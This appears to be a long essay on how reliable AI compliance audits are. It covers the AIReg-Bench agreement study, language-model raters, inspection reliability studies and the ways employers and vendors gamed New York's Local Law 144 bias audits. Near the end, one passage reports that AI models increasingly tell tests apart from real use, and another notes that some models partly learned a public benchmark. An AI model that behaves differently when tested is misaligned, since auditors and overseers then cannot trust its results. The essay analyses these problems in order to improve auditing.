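The most direct test of agreement on the AI Act, *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), uses fictional systems. The researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts from technical documentation, the file in which a provider explains how its system meets the Act. The excerpts cover eight high-risk uses, including hiring, exam proctoring and credit scoring. Each deals with a single article: 9 (risk management), 10 (data), 12 (logging), 14 (human oversight) or 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity). The researchers steered a third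 of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards subtle violations.

Two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student scored the excerpts. All six listed regulation as a specialism and attended a training session on the Act. Three of them read each excerpt and rated the probability that it showed compliance, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

Alpha was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues describe as moderate but too low for strong conclusions. Disagreement was highest on Articles 10 and 15, where the three scores for an excerpt had average standard deviations of 0.638 and 0.612, respectively. For comparison, scores of 3, 3 and 4 have a standard deviation of 0.47, and scores of 3, 4 and 5 have one of 0.82, so most disagreements were fairly mild.

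The worst disagreement was over a credit-scoring system under Article 9, which one assessor scored 1 and the other two scored 5. A provider that hired one of the three at random would have had a one-in-three chance of an almost certain fail, and otherwise would almost certainly have passed. The median score of 5 does not show this disagreement.

An excerpt about SafeRoute, an invented traffic system, shows why Article 10 is hard to apply. Outlying districts, many of them poor, contain about 35% of the road network but accounted for less than 12% of the incident reports in the data. The system underestimated the risk in these districts by 17% on average. The provider found the problem and adjusted the model but could not fully fix the underestimation, and it added a warning to the documentation.

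Auditor A from the CV example would fail these data, because the outlying districts' share of the reports is at least 66% lower than their share of the roads. Auditor B would probably pass them, because the districts' 12% of the 3.2 million reports is 384,000, far more than the 385 that Auditor B needs. A third auditor might object that road length is the wrong comparison if suburbs have fewer accidents. The three would also have to decide whether an honest warning about a known gap makes up for it.

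Assessors could mark an excerpt as difficult but rarely did. An auditor who finds a case easy should therefore not assume a colleague would reach the same conclusion.

The study is limited evidence about real audits, because its assessors were not working auditors and judged a short text on one article without seeing the system or questioning its developers. Real auditors might agree more, because they can ask about anything unclear, or less, because they choose what evidence to collect, whereas all three assessors read the same page. The scores also date from around September 2025, when no harmonised standard for the Act existed.

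### Strict assessors and disputed cases

Assessors can disagree because one is stricter about everything, or because they see a particular case differently. An invented example shows the difference. Three assessors score five files, and a score of 4 or more is a pass.

| File | First assessor | Strict assessor | Assessor with a different reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
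| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Average | 3.6 | 2.6 | 3.6 |

The strict assessor always scores one point below the first assessor and passes one file instead of three. Lowering the strict assessor's pass mark to 3 would make their verdicts match on every file. The assessor with a different reading gives files 1 and 5 the same score, but the first assessor passes one and fails the other, so no change of pass mark would make those two assessors agree. Their average scores are identical, so comparing averages would not reveal the disagreement.

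A good part of the disagreement in AIReg-Bench comes from assessors being consistently harsh or lenient. One assessor tended to score low, with an average bias of −0.917 points, and another high, with an average bias of +0.600. Without these two, alpha rises from 0.651 to 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept them in the main analysis because dropping people after seeing their scores is an easy way to make agreement look better. The increase overstates the effect of harshness and leniency, since removing the two assessors also removes their disagreements about particular cases. Subtracting each assessor's average bias from their scores would be a cleaner test.

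Training could plausibly correct a consistent bias, because a strict assessor can learn what colleagues accept. It may do less to resolve disagreements about particular cases. *The reproducibility of psychiatric evaluations of work disability* reports that intensive training may have brought psychiatrists' estimates of patients' capacity to work closer together. The training did not change the estimates' reliability, which in such studies means how well they distinguish one patient from another.

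The credit-scoring dispute looks like a disagreement about the particular case. Even if the strictest assessor gave the 1 and the most lenient gave one of the 5s, their usual biases would explain only about 1.5 of the 4 points between them. The rest may come from open terms in Article 9, such as "acceptable" risk, or from an oversight, such as a missed sentence. The scores alone can't distinguish these explanations, but the assessors' written reasons might, because an assessor who noticed a safeguard and considered it inadequate would probably mention it.

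### Language models on the same files

Marino and colleagues also gave the 120 excerpts to ten language models, with nearly the same instructions, and compared each model's scores with the median of the three human scores. The table shows weighted kappa, a measure of agreement in which large gaps count much more than small ones, and how often each model scored at, above or below the human median.

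| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score | Higher | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
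| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was within one point of the human median on all but 7 excerpts. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so these figures probably understate what models can do now.

Gemini's 0.863 and the humans' 0.651 are different statistics, so they don't show that the model is more consistent than the lawyers. Gemini's scores were compared with the median of three people, which is easier to match than any one person's scores because it smooths out individual quirks. A fairer test is to replace one assessor with a model and check whether the model's scores are closer to the remaining assessors' scores than the replaced person's were. On 60 of the excerpts, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed this test for all three assessors,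 GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none.

Models can be consistently lenient too. GPT-4o scored the excerpts 0.46 points too high on average. When the researchers told it to be "harsh but fair", its average bias fell to 0.13 points, but its kappa also fell, from 0.775 to 0.722. The instruction made the model stricter overall but no better at identifying which excerpts deserved a low score.

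### Agreement on what kind of duty a clause contains

Another study of the AI Act reports somewhat higher agreement, but on an easier question. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) splits Articles 9 to 15 into 87 separate requirements. Four raters who work in AI engineering and research then sorted these into three types. The vote, weighted by the raters' confidence, resulted in 27 duties that address a risk specific to AI, 40 duties to run a process and 20 duties to produce a document.

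The raters' overall agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.69. They agreed most on documents (0.73) and least on AI risks (0.61), where one pair reached only 0.46. This makes sense, since it is easy to see that a duty to provide contact details concerns documentation, but deciding whether a clause addresses a risk specific to AI takes more judgement. Some clauses also fit two types, such as Article 9, which requires providers to establish a risk management system and to document it.

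The study measures whether people can agree on what kind of duty a clause contains, not whether they would agree that a system complies. All four raters could classify "sufficiently representative" as a requirement about AI risk and still disagree about whether the CV company's data meets it.

The figure of 0.69 may also overstate how reliable the raters were. Before the main task, they practised on 21 of the 87 requirements, discussing their differences and revising the instructions until agreement reached 0.61. Those 21 were then included in the final set. The raters also worked for the same institution, and Schnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that agreement within such a group shows consistency, not that the classification is correct.

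### Schools, hospitals and nursing homes

Older inspection regimes offer better evidence about real visits by working inspectors. *Do two inspectors inspecting the same school make consistent decisions?* (2017) describes an experiment by Ofsted, England's school inspectorate. Two inspectors visited the same primary school on the same day. They first met the headteacher together, then collected evidence separately. Each had to decide whether the school was still good or needed a full inspection because it might have declined or might now be outstanding.

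The inspectors agreed in 22 of 24 schools, and weighted kappa was 0.795. In one of the two disputed schools, they heard the same leaders at the same meeting but formed opposite views of them. One inspector suspected the school was outstanding, while the other was not sure it was still good. Both wanted a full inspection, so they would have counted as agreeing if the only question had been whether to hold one. In the other disputed school, the second inspector did not get to speak to the chair of governors, so the two inspectors had different evidence.

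These results are encouraging, but the sample was small. With 22 agreements out of 24, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 98%. Ofsted had hoped for about 80 schools, and it included only fairly large primary schools that it had already rated good. Inspectors could also ask for more evidence instead of giving a firm verdict, which makes agreement easier.

Keeping the inspectors apart was difficult. Schools Week's *Ofsted double inspection pilot thwarted after inspectors spoke frequently* reports that in an earlier trial at seven schools, some pairs talked often, and in two cases they produced a single shared outcome. Such agreement is weak evidence of what each inspector would have decided alone.

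Hospital inspectors in England agreed more on how good a service was than on which area of quality was involved. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, asked 286 members of inspection teams to read ten short descriptions taken from earlier reports. The inspectors rated each one on a four-point scale from inadequate to outstanding and assigned it to one of five areas, such as safety or leadership. Agreement between individual inspectors (alpha) was about 0.79 for the ratings but only 0.34 for the areas. A missing translation service, for instance, makes care less safe, less effective and less responsive to patients, so an inspector could reasonably assign it to any of those three areas.

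Agreement also depended heavily on the case. For one description, 93% of inspectors chose "good", while another split them almost evenly between "good" and "requires improvement". Some people tended to rate high or low, but this tendency, profession and experience together explained only a small part of the variation. Boyd and colleagues suspect that inspectors were generally unsure what the categories meant.

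*Reliability of the Nursing Home Survey Process* (Lee, Gajewski and Thompson, 2006) studied Kansas nursing homes that two teams inspected together. The teams largely agreed on the number of deficiencies, with an intraclass correlation of 0.87 (1 would mean they always reported the same number). But they often disagreed about how serious a deficiency was, or which regulation the home had broken.

Comparing AI audits by their totals can hide disagreements between auditors. Suppose two auditors each report three violations by the CV company. One lists problems with data, logging and accuracy, and the other lists problems with oversight, instructions and risk management. The totals match, but the company would fix different things depending on which auditor it hired.

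Detailed rules do not guarantee agreement either. Boyd and colleagues cite research that found high reliability among inspectors of nursing homes in Australia and low reliability in the United States. They suggest that a few broad standards may work better than many detailed ones, because inspectors can keep them all in mind and discuss whether they have enough evidence for each. This explanation is uncertain because the two countries differ in other ways, but replacing one open term with 40 narrow criteria could give auditors more to disagree about.

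### Real auditors and real AI systems

No published study appears to have had several practising auditors independently assess the same real AI system against a legal requirement. Over half of the documents on AI audits that Davis and colleagues reviewed did not specify who the auditor was.

The closest evidence comes from a small test in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026), in which two assessors examined KServe and vLLM, two open-source programs for running AI models. The assessors scored 15 security controls for each program from 0 to 3, using written scoring rules and a list of files to inspect. They gave the same score in 18 of 30 cases (60%) and were more than one point apart only once.

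| Statistic for the same 30 pairs of scores | Value |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 60% |
| Agreement to within one point | 96.7% |
| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | 0.41 |
| Cohen's kappa, linear weights | 0.58 |
| Cohen's kappa, quadratic weights | 0.73 |

The last figure makes agreement look much better than the unweighted kappa does. Weights make sense if scoring a 2 instead of a 3 does little harm, but they are misleading if the pass mark lies between those two scores.

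Neither assessor was consistently stricter, as the first gave the higher score in five of the disputed cases and the second in seven. On two controls, incident response and publishing checksums for model files, they differed in the same direction for both programs, so they may have understood those criteria differently. Huang and colleagues trace many of the disputes to controls that a project describes in its documentation but does not visibly enforce. Auditors of human oversight face the same problem when override policies are written down but not put into practice.

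This was not an audit under the AI Act, and the terms in the scoring rules were much narrower than "appropriate" or "sufficiently representative". Two people with a shared rubric and the same files gave identical scores only 60% of the time, so auditors who have to write their own criteria could well agree less often. But 30 pairs of scores from two people are weak evidence for any general rate of agreement.

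Cost and secrecy help explain why nobody has run a larger study. Marino and colleagues found little or no public documentation from real systems under the Act, and they cite estimates that one assessment can take two and a half days and cost €7,500. At that price, having five auditors each assess 20 systems would cost about €750,000. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) suggests that a future oversight body could check the quality of audits by having a separate auditor repeat them with equivalent access. If that body published the results, readers could see how often different auditors reach the same verdict.

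### Why agreement does not make a reading right

Perfect agreement would show that auditors apply a requirement in the same way, but they could all be applying it wrongly. If every auditor of the CV tool decided that a stop button makes oversight effective, alpha would be 1 even if no recruiter ever noticed an error. A court that later read Article 14 as requiring people to catch errors would reject all of those verdicts.

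Assessors often agree more when a test is simpler, but the test may then be less relevant to what they are supposed to judge. Ofsted's *The nuance of reliability studies* (2019) notes that inspectors would agree more often if they only asked a standard list of yes-or-no questions, but most people would not think this a good way to judge the quality of education. The checklists for human oversight have the same weakness.

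Assessors can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. It also cites a study of nine language models used as judges, which together carried only about as much information as two independent votes. A unanimous verdict from those nine would therefore be much weaker evidence than nine independent verdicts that agreed.

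The AIReg-Bench results may include an example of assessors agreeing because they share a bias. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini had a kappa of 0.92 with each other, higher than either had with the human median, and each gave 42.5% of the excerpts a higher score than the lawyers did. Someone using one model to check the other would have found almost nothing to correct. Human auditors who trained at the same firm or use the same template could also share a bias.

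The lawyers' median can't be treated as the correct answer either. The researchers knew which flaw they had asked the model to write into each excerpt, but they did not treat that as proof of a violation, because the model might have written something else or added an adequate safeguard. An assessor who misses an obvious planted flaw has made a mistake. But when a provider has found a gap, reduced it and disclosed what remains, as in the SafeRoute excerpt, there may be no correct answer to check against until a regulator or court decides.

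Until then, a majority verdict is a poor substitute for the assessors' reasons. The person who gave the credit-scoring system a 1 may have misread the file, or may have been the only one of the three to notice a real defect. Comparing their written explanations might show which happened, whereas averaging the three scores would hide the disagreement.

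## How can a system pass the test without meeting the requirement?

Assessors should disagree less about a formula than about a word like "fair". For example, New York City's rules prescribe a calculation for bias, so auditors do not have to work out what the word means. Under the city's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor check the tools for bias every year.

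The result is called an impact ratio. The rules, which American Legal Publishing reproduces, define it as a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most selected group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.50, or 0.8. When a tool gives scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor does the calculation for sex, race or ethnicity, and combinations of the two.

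Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. Other discrimination law still applies, and under the federal four-fifths rule a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as a sign of discrimination. A low published ratio could therefore help someone sue the employer.

Employers have reason to want ratios above 0.8, or no published ratios. The formula defines bias for the auditor, but it doesn't settle which tools the law covers, whose data the auditor uses or which groups appear in the results. Employers and the vendors that sell the tools make many of these choices.

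### The employers that published nothing

New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it replaces or "substantially assists" human decisions. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists the three situations that count: the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human judgement. Two employers could use the same software, and one could avoid the law by telling its recruiters to give a phone interview as much weight as the software's output. Reid Skibell, a New York lawyer, told Law360 that employers can in effect opt out by deciding that the law does not apply to them.

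Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for the required documents in late 2023. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer may have no such tool, may have decided its tool falls outside the law, or may have put the report where a student could not find it in 30 minutes. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that an employer complied but cannot tell whether an employer with no visible report broke the law. When the researchers contacted the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer in the study had posted an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did not cover its tool.

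Several audit firms interviewed for a companion study reported having clients who paid for an audit and then withheld it. Withholding a report can make financial sense because the penalty is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a discrimination suit based on the published ratios could cost much more.

It would also explain why the published results looked so good. Only 9 of the 386 ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet people in the audit industry told the interviewers that many tools, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. The researchers could not prove that employers had hidden bad results, and people who sell audits may exaggerate the need for them. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the study began, but they could not find out why.

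*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) analysed all the audits the researchers could find from the law's first 16 months, 116 audits in 44 reports. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits, which seems to contradict the earlier result. Part of the difference is that the earlier figure was the share of ratios below 0.8, while this one is the share of audits with at least one such ratio. Wright and colleagues' 13 distinct reports contained about 30 ratios each. If every ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about half of such reports would contain at least one. A vendor and its critics could therefore accurately describe the same results as "98% above the line" and "half of audits show a problem".

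### How pooling hides a gap

The rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. In the city's example, a vendor supplies records from multiple employers, and the tool selected 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women. The ratio of women's selection rate to men's is therefore 0.979. A good pooled ratio like this can conceal a bad one for a particular job.

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
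|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 50 of 100 (50%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 0.60 |
| Job B | 60 of 400 (15%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 1.00 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 500 (22%) | 135 of 500 (27%) | 0.81 |

In job A, the tool would have had to select 80 more women to match the men's rate. In the pooled figures, women seem to have an advantage instead. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, occurs because most of the women applied for job A, where the tool selects 34% of all applicants, while most of the men applied for job B, where it selects 15%.

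Pooling data can also create a gap between groups. In 1973 the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women who applied to its graduate programmes, a ratio just below 0.8. Peter Bickel and colleagues showed in 1975 that women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex, and that few departments favoured men.

Pooling data can be legitimate, since an employer with 40 applicants a year cannot calculate a meaningful ratio for each ethnic group. But the auditor could report each job or employer separately where there is enough data, and New York does not require this. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data was in the audit on its website. Reports on the same vendor's tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seem to share some results, which the rules on pooling may well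 permit. An applicant to one of these companies learns little from its report about how that company uses the tool, especially since employers can set different cut-off scores.

### Missing applicants and invented ones

An auditor who lacks enough real records may use "test data", which the rules define as anything other than historical data. About 16% of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues studied used test data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Another used test data in which every group had the same selection rate. With enough random scores, every group will have a ratio close to 1, regardless of how the tool scores real applicants.

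In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several audits these applicants far outnumbered those whose race and sex were known. The auditor must disclose their number but leaves them out of the ratios.

Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 applicants from one ethnic group, and the most selected group has a rate of 45%. The ratio of the first group's rate to the second's is 0.89. Now suppose another 20 applicants didn't give their ethnicity. If all 20 belonged to the first group and the tool rejected them, the group's rate would be 40 out of 120 and the ratio would be 0.74. If the tool selected all 20, the rate would be 60 out of 120 and the ratio would be 1.11.

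Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the published audits that gave the necessary figures, and 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The 70% figure is a worst case because it assigns all the unknown applicants to whichever group the researchers are examining. When they divided the unknown applicants in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Neither figure shows that the tools were biased, but both show that some of the reassuring ratios are weak evidence of fairness.

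Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 20% of the ratios were missing for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) points out that several groups make up less than 2% of the city's population. Women of two or more races, for example, make up 1.8%, or about 129,000 people.

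The 2% rule exists because ratios based on a handful of people are unreliable, but it sets the minimum group size as a share of the sample when it should set a number of people. In a sample of 200 applicants, a group of four is large enough to include. In a sample of 100,000, an auditor may exclude a group of 1,900, about five times the 385 records that Auditor B required for the CV tool.

### What the city's inspectors missed

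A regulator could have caught some of these problems. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of the law. According to DLA Piper, the responsible city department had examined 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

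*Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) adds that the department received very few complaints and never checked whether its complaints system worked. The system often failed, and 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools were misrouted. The department has agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

From October 2027, Connecticut will instead require employers to tell people about automated hiring tools, without requiring them to audit the tools for bias. Employers will have no mandatory audit to game, but applicants will not get any figures on bias.

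### Five routes around a test

Getting from a clause to a verdict involves a series of choices, and several of them gave New York's employers and vendors a chance to pass the test without meeting the requirement. The table lists the main ways to do this, the choice each one involves, and how the company that sells the CV tool could use it.

| Route | Choice point | In New York | For the CV tool |
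|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow the scope | Scope | Decide that the tool does not "substantially assist" | Submit only the version for warehouse jobs |
| Choose a favourable metric | Measure and threshold | Compare groups at the median, not at the real cut-off | Report the share of each group in the data, not the error rate |
| Prepare the sample | Evidence | Pool employers, or use artificial data | Add 85 near-copies to the smallest group's 300 records |
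| Write documents for the inspection | Evidence | Adopt a policy that recruiters give the tool limited weight | Write an override policy that no recruiter has read |
| Choose a lenient auditor | All of them | Hire a firm that does only the minimum | Hire Auditor A again, and not Auditor B |

Some of these moves are dishonest, such as adding near-copies to satisfy Auditor B. Others are defensible, such as hiring Auditor A, and those are harder to stop. If each of the six choice points has two defensible options, there are 64 ways to get from the clause to a verdict, and a company that is allowed to choose among them needs only one that ends in a pass.

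The choice of metric can hide a large difference in how often two groups are selected. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) consider two equally large groups whose scores both average 50 but are more spread out in one group. With standard deviations of 8 and 12, half of each group scores above the median, so the law's ratio, which compares those shares, is a perfect 1.0. But an employer that interviews only people who score at least 62 would interview about 7% of the first group and 16% of the second, a ratio of 0.42.

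The researchers, who work for the audit firm Holistic AI, also found the problem in data on 77,460 real candidates. A recruitment company had trained ten models and advanced people who scored 50 or more. The researchers compared the law's median-based ratio with the ratio at the company's cut-off, for sex and for ethnicity. The two ratios fell on opposite sides of 0.8 in 4 of the 20 comparisons, and in 3 of those 4 the gap showed up only at the company's cut-off.

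The cut-off can even reverse which group seems to benefit. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) had the language model GPT-3.5 rate 801 applicants for teaching jobs in Texas from 1 to 5. When only a 5 counted as success, Black and Hispanic applicants did better than white applicants. When a 4 was enough, white applicants did better, and when a 3 was enough, the groups were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, but a vendor with the same results could truthfully report that the groups were nearly equal by choosing a cut-off of 3.

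### Why people expect tests to fail

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers rely on them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A measure is useful because it normally correlates with something people care about. When nobody is trying to influence it, an impact ratio close to 1 is some evidence that a tool treats groups alike. Once a lawsuit may depend on the ratio, the company looks for the cheapest way to raise it, and changing the sample costs less than changing the tool.

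English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood reported in 2006 that a third of the services had "corrected" some response times to bring them under the limit.

But targets can also work. Carol Propper and colleagues found that England's targets for hospital waiting times actually shortened waits compared with Scotland, which did not enforce targets in the same way. The choking test for toys is hard to game because a manufacturer can pass only by making the part too big for the cylinder, which makes the toy safer. Numbers are therefore still worth using, but Goodhart's law is a reason to be wary of measures that are easier to fake than to improve.

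In *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power blamed auditing itself. Auditors often cannot check an activity directly, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit, and the public feels reassured although nobody has shown that the activity has improved. The CV company's well-documented target of catching only 40% of errors would be an example.

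Power drew mainly on British examples and interpreted audits without measuring their effects. He showed convincingly how an audit can become a ritual, but not how often this happens.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination without clearly defining it. Employers wrote policies, opened equal opportunity offices and set up complaint procedures. Edelman called these "symbolic structures" because they visibly signaled respect for the law whether or not they reduced discrimination. Judges began to accept them as evidence of fair treatment. In a 2011 study of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, Edelman and colleagues found that judges increasingly did so without examining whether the structures worked.

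Connecticut's new law could create the same problem because it lets courts consider an employer's anti-bias testing when deciding discrimination claims. If a judge asks only whether the employer ran a test, even a worthless test will count in the employer's favor.

Symbolic compliance can still produce results. In a 2006 study of 708 American workplaces, Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly found that the share of women and Black people in management tended to rise after employers made particular people responsible for diversity. Diversity training had little effect. Either measure can look merely symbolic in a company's files, so an auditor needs evidence of results to tell which one works.

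### Random samples

Auditors can guard against hand-picked data by drawing the sample themselves. Suppose a tool's true impact ratio is 0.75, and results from samples of the usual size vary around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.05. A single random sample has a 16% chance of showing a ratio of 0.8 or more. A company that draws ten random samples and submits the best one has an 82% chance of reaching 0.8.

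One New York auditor told interviewers that the city's guidance includes so little about sampling that someone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows of data with excellent results. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino suspect from the make-up of some published samples that the data did not come from New York.

Random sampling only works if the auditor can sample from all the records. If the company deleted the unfavorable ones first, even a random sample of the rest will look fine. The auditor can check for missing records by comparing the company's log with a record the company does not control, such as a job site's count of the applications it forwarded.

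Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who work for the audit firm Eticas, propose that regulators fully re-examine a small percentage of audited systems by running them together with the developers and auditors. How well this deters cheating depends on the penalty as well as the percentage. If New York re-examined 5% of systems and always imposed the maximum fine for a single year-long violation, a cheating employer would face an expected fine of about $27,000, which a large company could easily afford.

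Benjamin Olken tested more frequent audits on over 600 village road projects in Indonesia. He reported in 2007 that raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. But project officials also gave more jobs to their relatives, which the audits were less likely to penalise. An auditor who stops one way of evading a requirement should therefore check whether the company has started using another.

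### Undisclosed test cases

A company can prepare for test cases it has seen. In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote a new set of school arithmetic problems to match a popular public test for language models. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, which suggests they had partly learned the public test. The best models of the time showed little sign of this.

Auditors of a hiring tool could write their own CVs and submit them. This requires black-box access, which lets auditors choose the inputs and see the outputs without seeing how the system works. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that auditors should have at least this much access because it protects the company's trade secrets, lets auditors test situations that have not yet arisen, and ensures that nobody can blame the results on something other than the system. Auditors may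 still need documents and interviews, since black-box access does not reveal a developer's intentions or whether the developer follows good practice.

Keeping test cases secret doesn't fix a badly chosen test. Gaebler and colleagues gave eight language models applications that were identical except for names, pronouns and other signs of race and sex. The models generally rated women and ethnic minority candidates moderately higher. A vendor could pass this test by having its tool delete names and pronouns before reading a CV, even if the auditor kept every test CV secret. But when the researchers deleted names and pronouns from the real applications, the differences in selection rates hardly changed, since other details can also reflect a person's background.

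The system may also recognise that it is taking a test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. Auditors should therefore make test CVs look like ordinary ones and mix them in with ordinary ones. They should do the same with the errors they plant to test human oversight.

### Several measures at once

A company that has to report many measures cannot report only the most favorable one. For tools that give scores, Filippi and colleagues propose two summary measures, the average impact ratio over all possible cut-offs and the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Both would have revealed the difference between their two groups with the same average.

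But applicants face only the cut-off that the employer uses. A tool could have a good average ratio across cut-offs and a terrible one at that cut-off, so the auditor should report that ratio too. Some useful checks are not statistical, such as the governance criteria that Lam and colleagues added for Local Law 144.

Adding measures also leads to more arguments over the results. Measures of fairness can conflict, as in the COMPAS dispute, so an auditor who required equality on all of them would fail almost every tool, and each company would explain why its own failure did not matter. The auditor has to decide beforehand which measures a tool must pass and which are only for information. No study in New York has tested whether additional measures reduce gaming, so the case for them is mostly mathematical.

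### Checks after deployment

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the classic example of a product that met the requirement only during the test. They passed laboratory emissions tests for years because their software detected the test conditions and turned the pollution controls fully on. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that two of the models emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on ordinary roads.

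Checks on a hiring tool in real use would also catch innocent changes, such as an update to the model or a manager raising the cut-off. The checks can cover human decisions too. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that a model's output may show who ranked highly, but not who got the job.

A check after deployment is much weaker if the company still decides what the auditor sees. Most of New York's audits used historical data from real hiring, but those data included unknown applicants and were pooled without explanation. Volkswagen's critics, by contrast, chose the cars and routes and used their own instruments.

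### Who picks and pays the auditor

Under Local Law 144, an auditor may not work for the employer or vendor, have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool. But the employer or vendor usually still chooses and pays the auditor, as platforms do under the Digital Services Act. In interviews, many New York auditors reported working for companies they already knew. Some early audits came from another department of the same employer.

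The best evidence on changing this arrangement comes from Gujarat, India, where polluting factories had to submit yearly environmental audits and chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year trial that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state regulator.

Researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group kept the old system. In the other, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Separate technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

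Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), when 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

This is strong evidence because the plants in the two groups differed only by chance. But the trial combined random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements, so it does not show how much each contributed. A city that assigned AI auditors at random but never checked their work might see a much smaller improvement.

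In the Gujarat trial, a technician could measure the same chimney again and compare the result with a legal limit. Many AI audits can't be checked this way. Somebody could recalculate an impact ratio from the full data, so the Gujarat reforms would suit Local Law 144 quite well. They would help less with a requirement like "sufficiently representative". Auditors A and B would still disagree about the CV company's data if a central fund paid them both, because neither was trying to please the client. But the company could no longer choose whichever auditor it preferred.

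### Whether to publish the test

Companies need to know what an auditor will check, and auditors who share published criteria are more likely to reach the same verdict. But a company that knows Auditor B wants 385 records per group may stop collecting at 385, even if its tool needs far more to work well for that group.

Driving examiners deal with a similar problem by publishing the skills they test but choosing the route themselves. An AI auditor could publish the formula, the groups, the threshold and the rule for combining results, but keep secret the sample, the test CVs and the date of any visit. The company would then know what it had to achieve but not exactly which cases to prepare for.

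If the auditor keeps the test cases secret, a company that fails them cannot easily check whether the auditor made a mistake. The auditor could show the company the cases after the verdict, but would then need new ones for the next audit, and these would have to be equally difficult for the results to be comparable.

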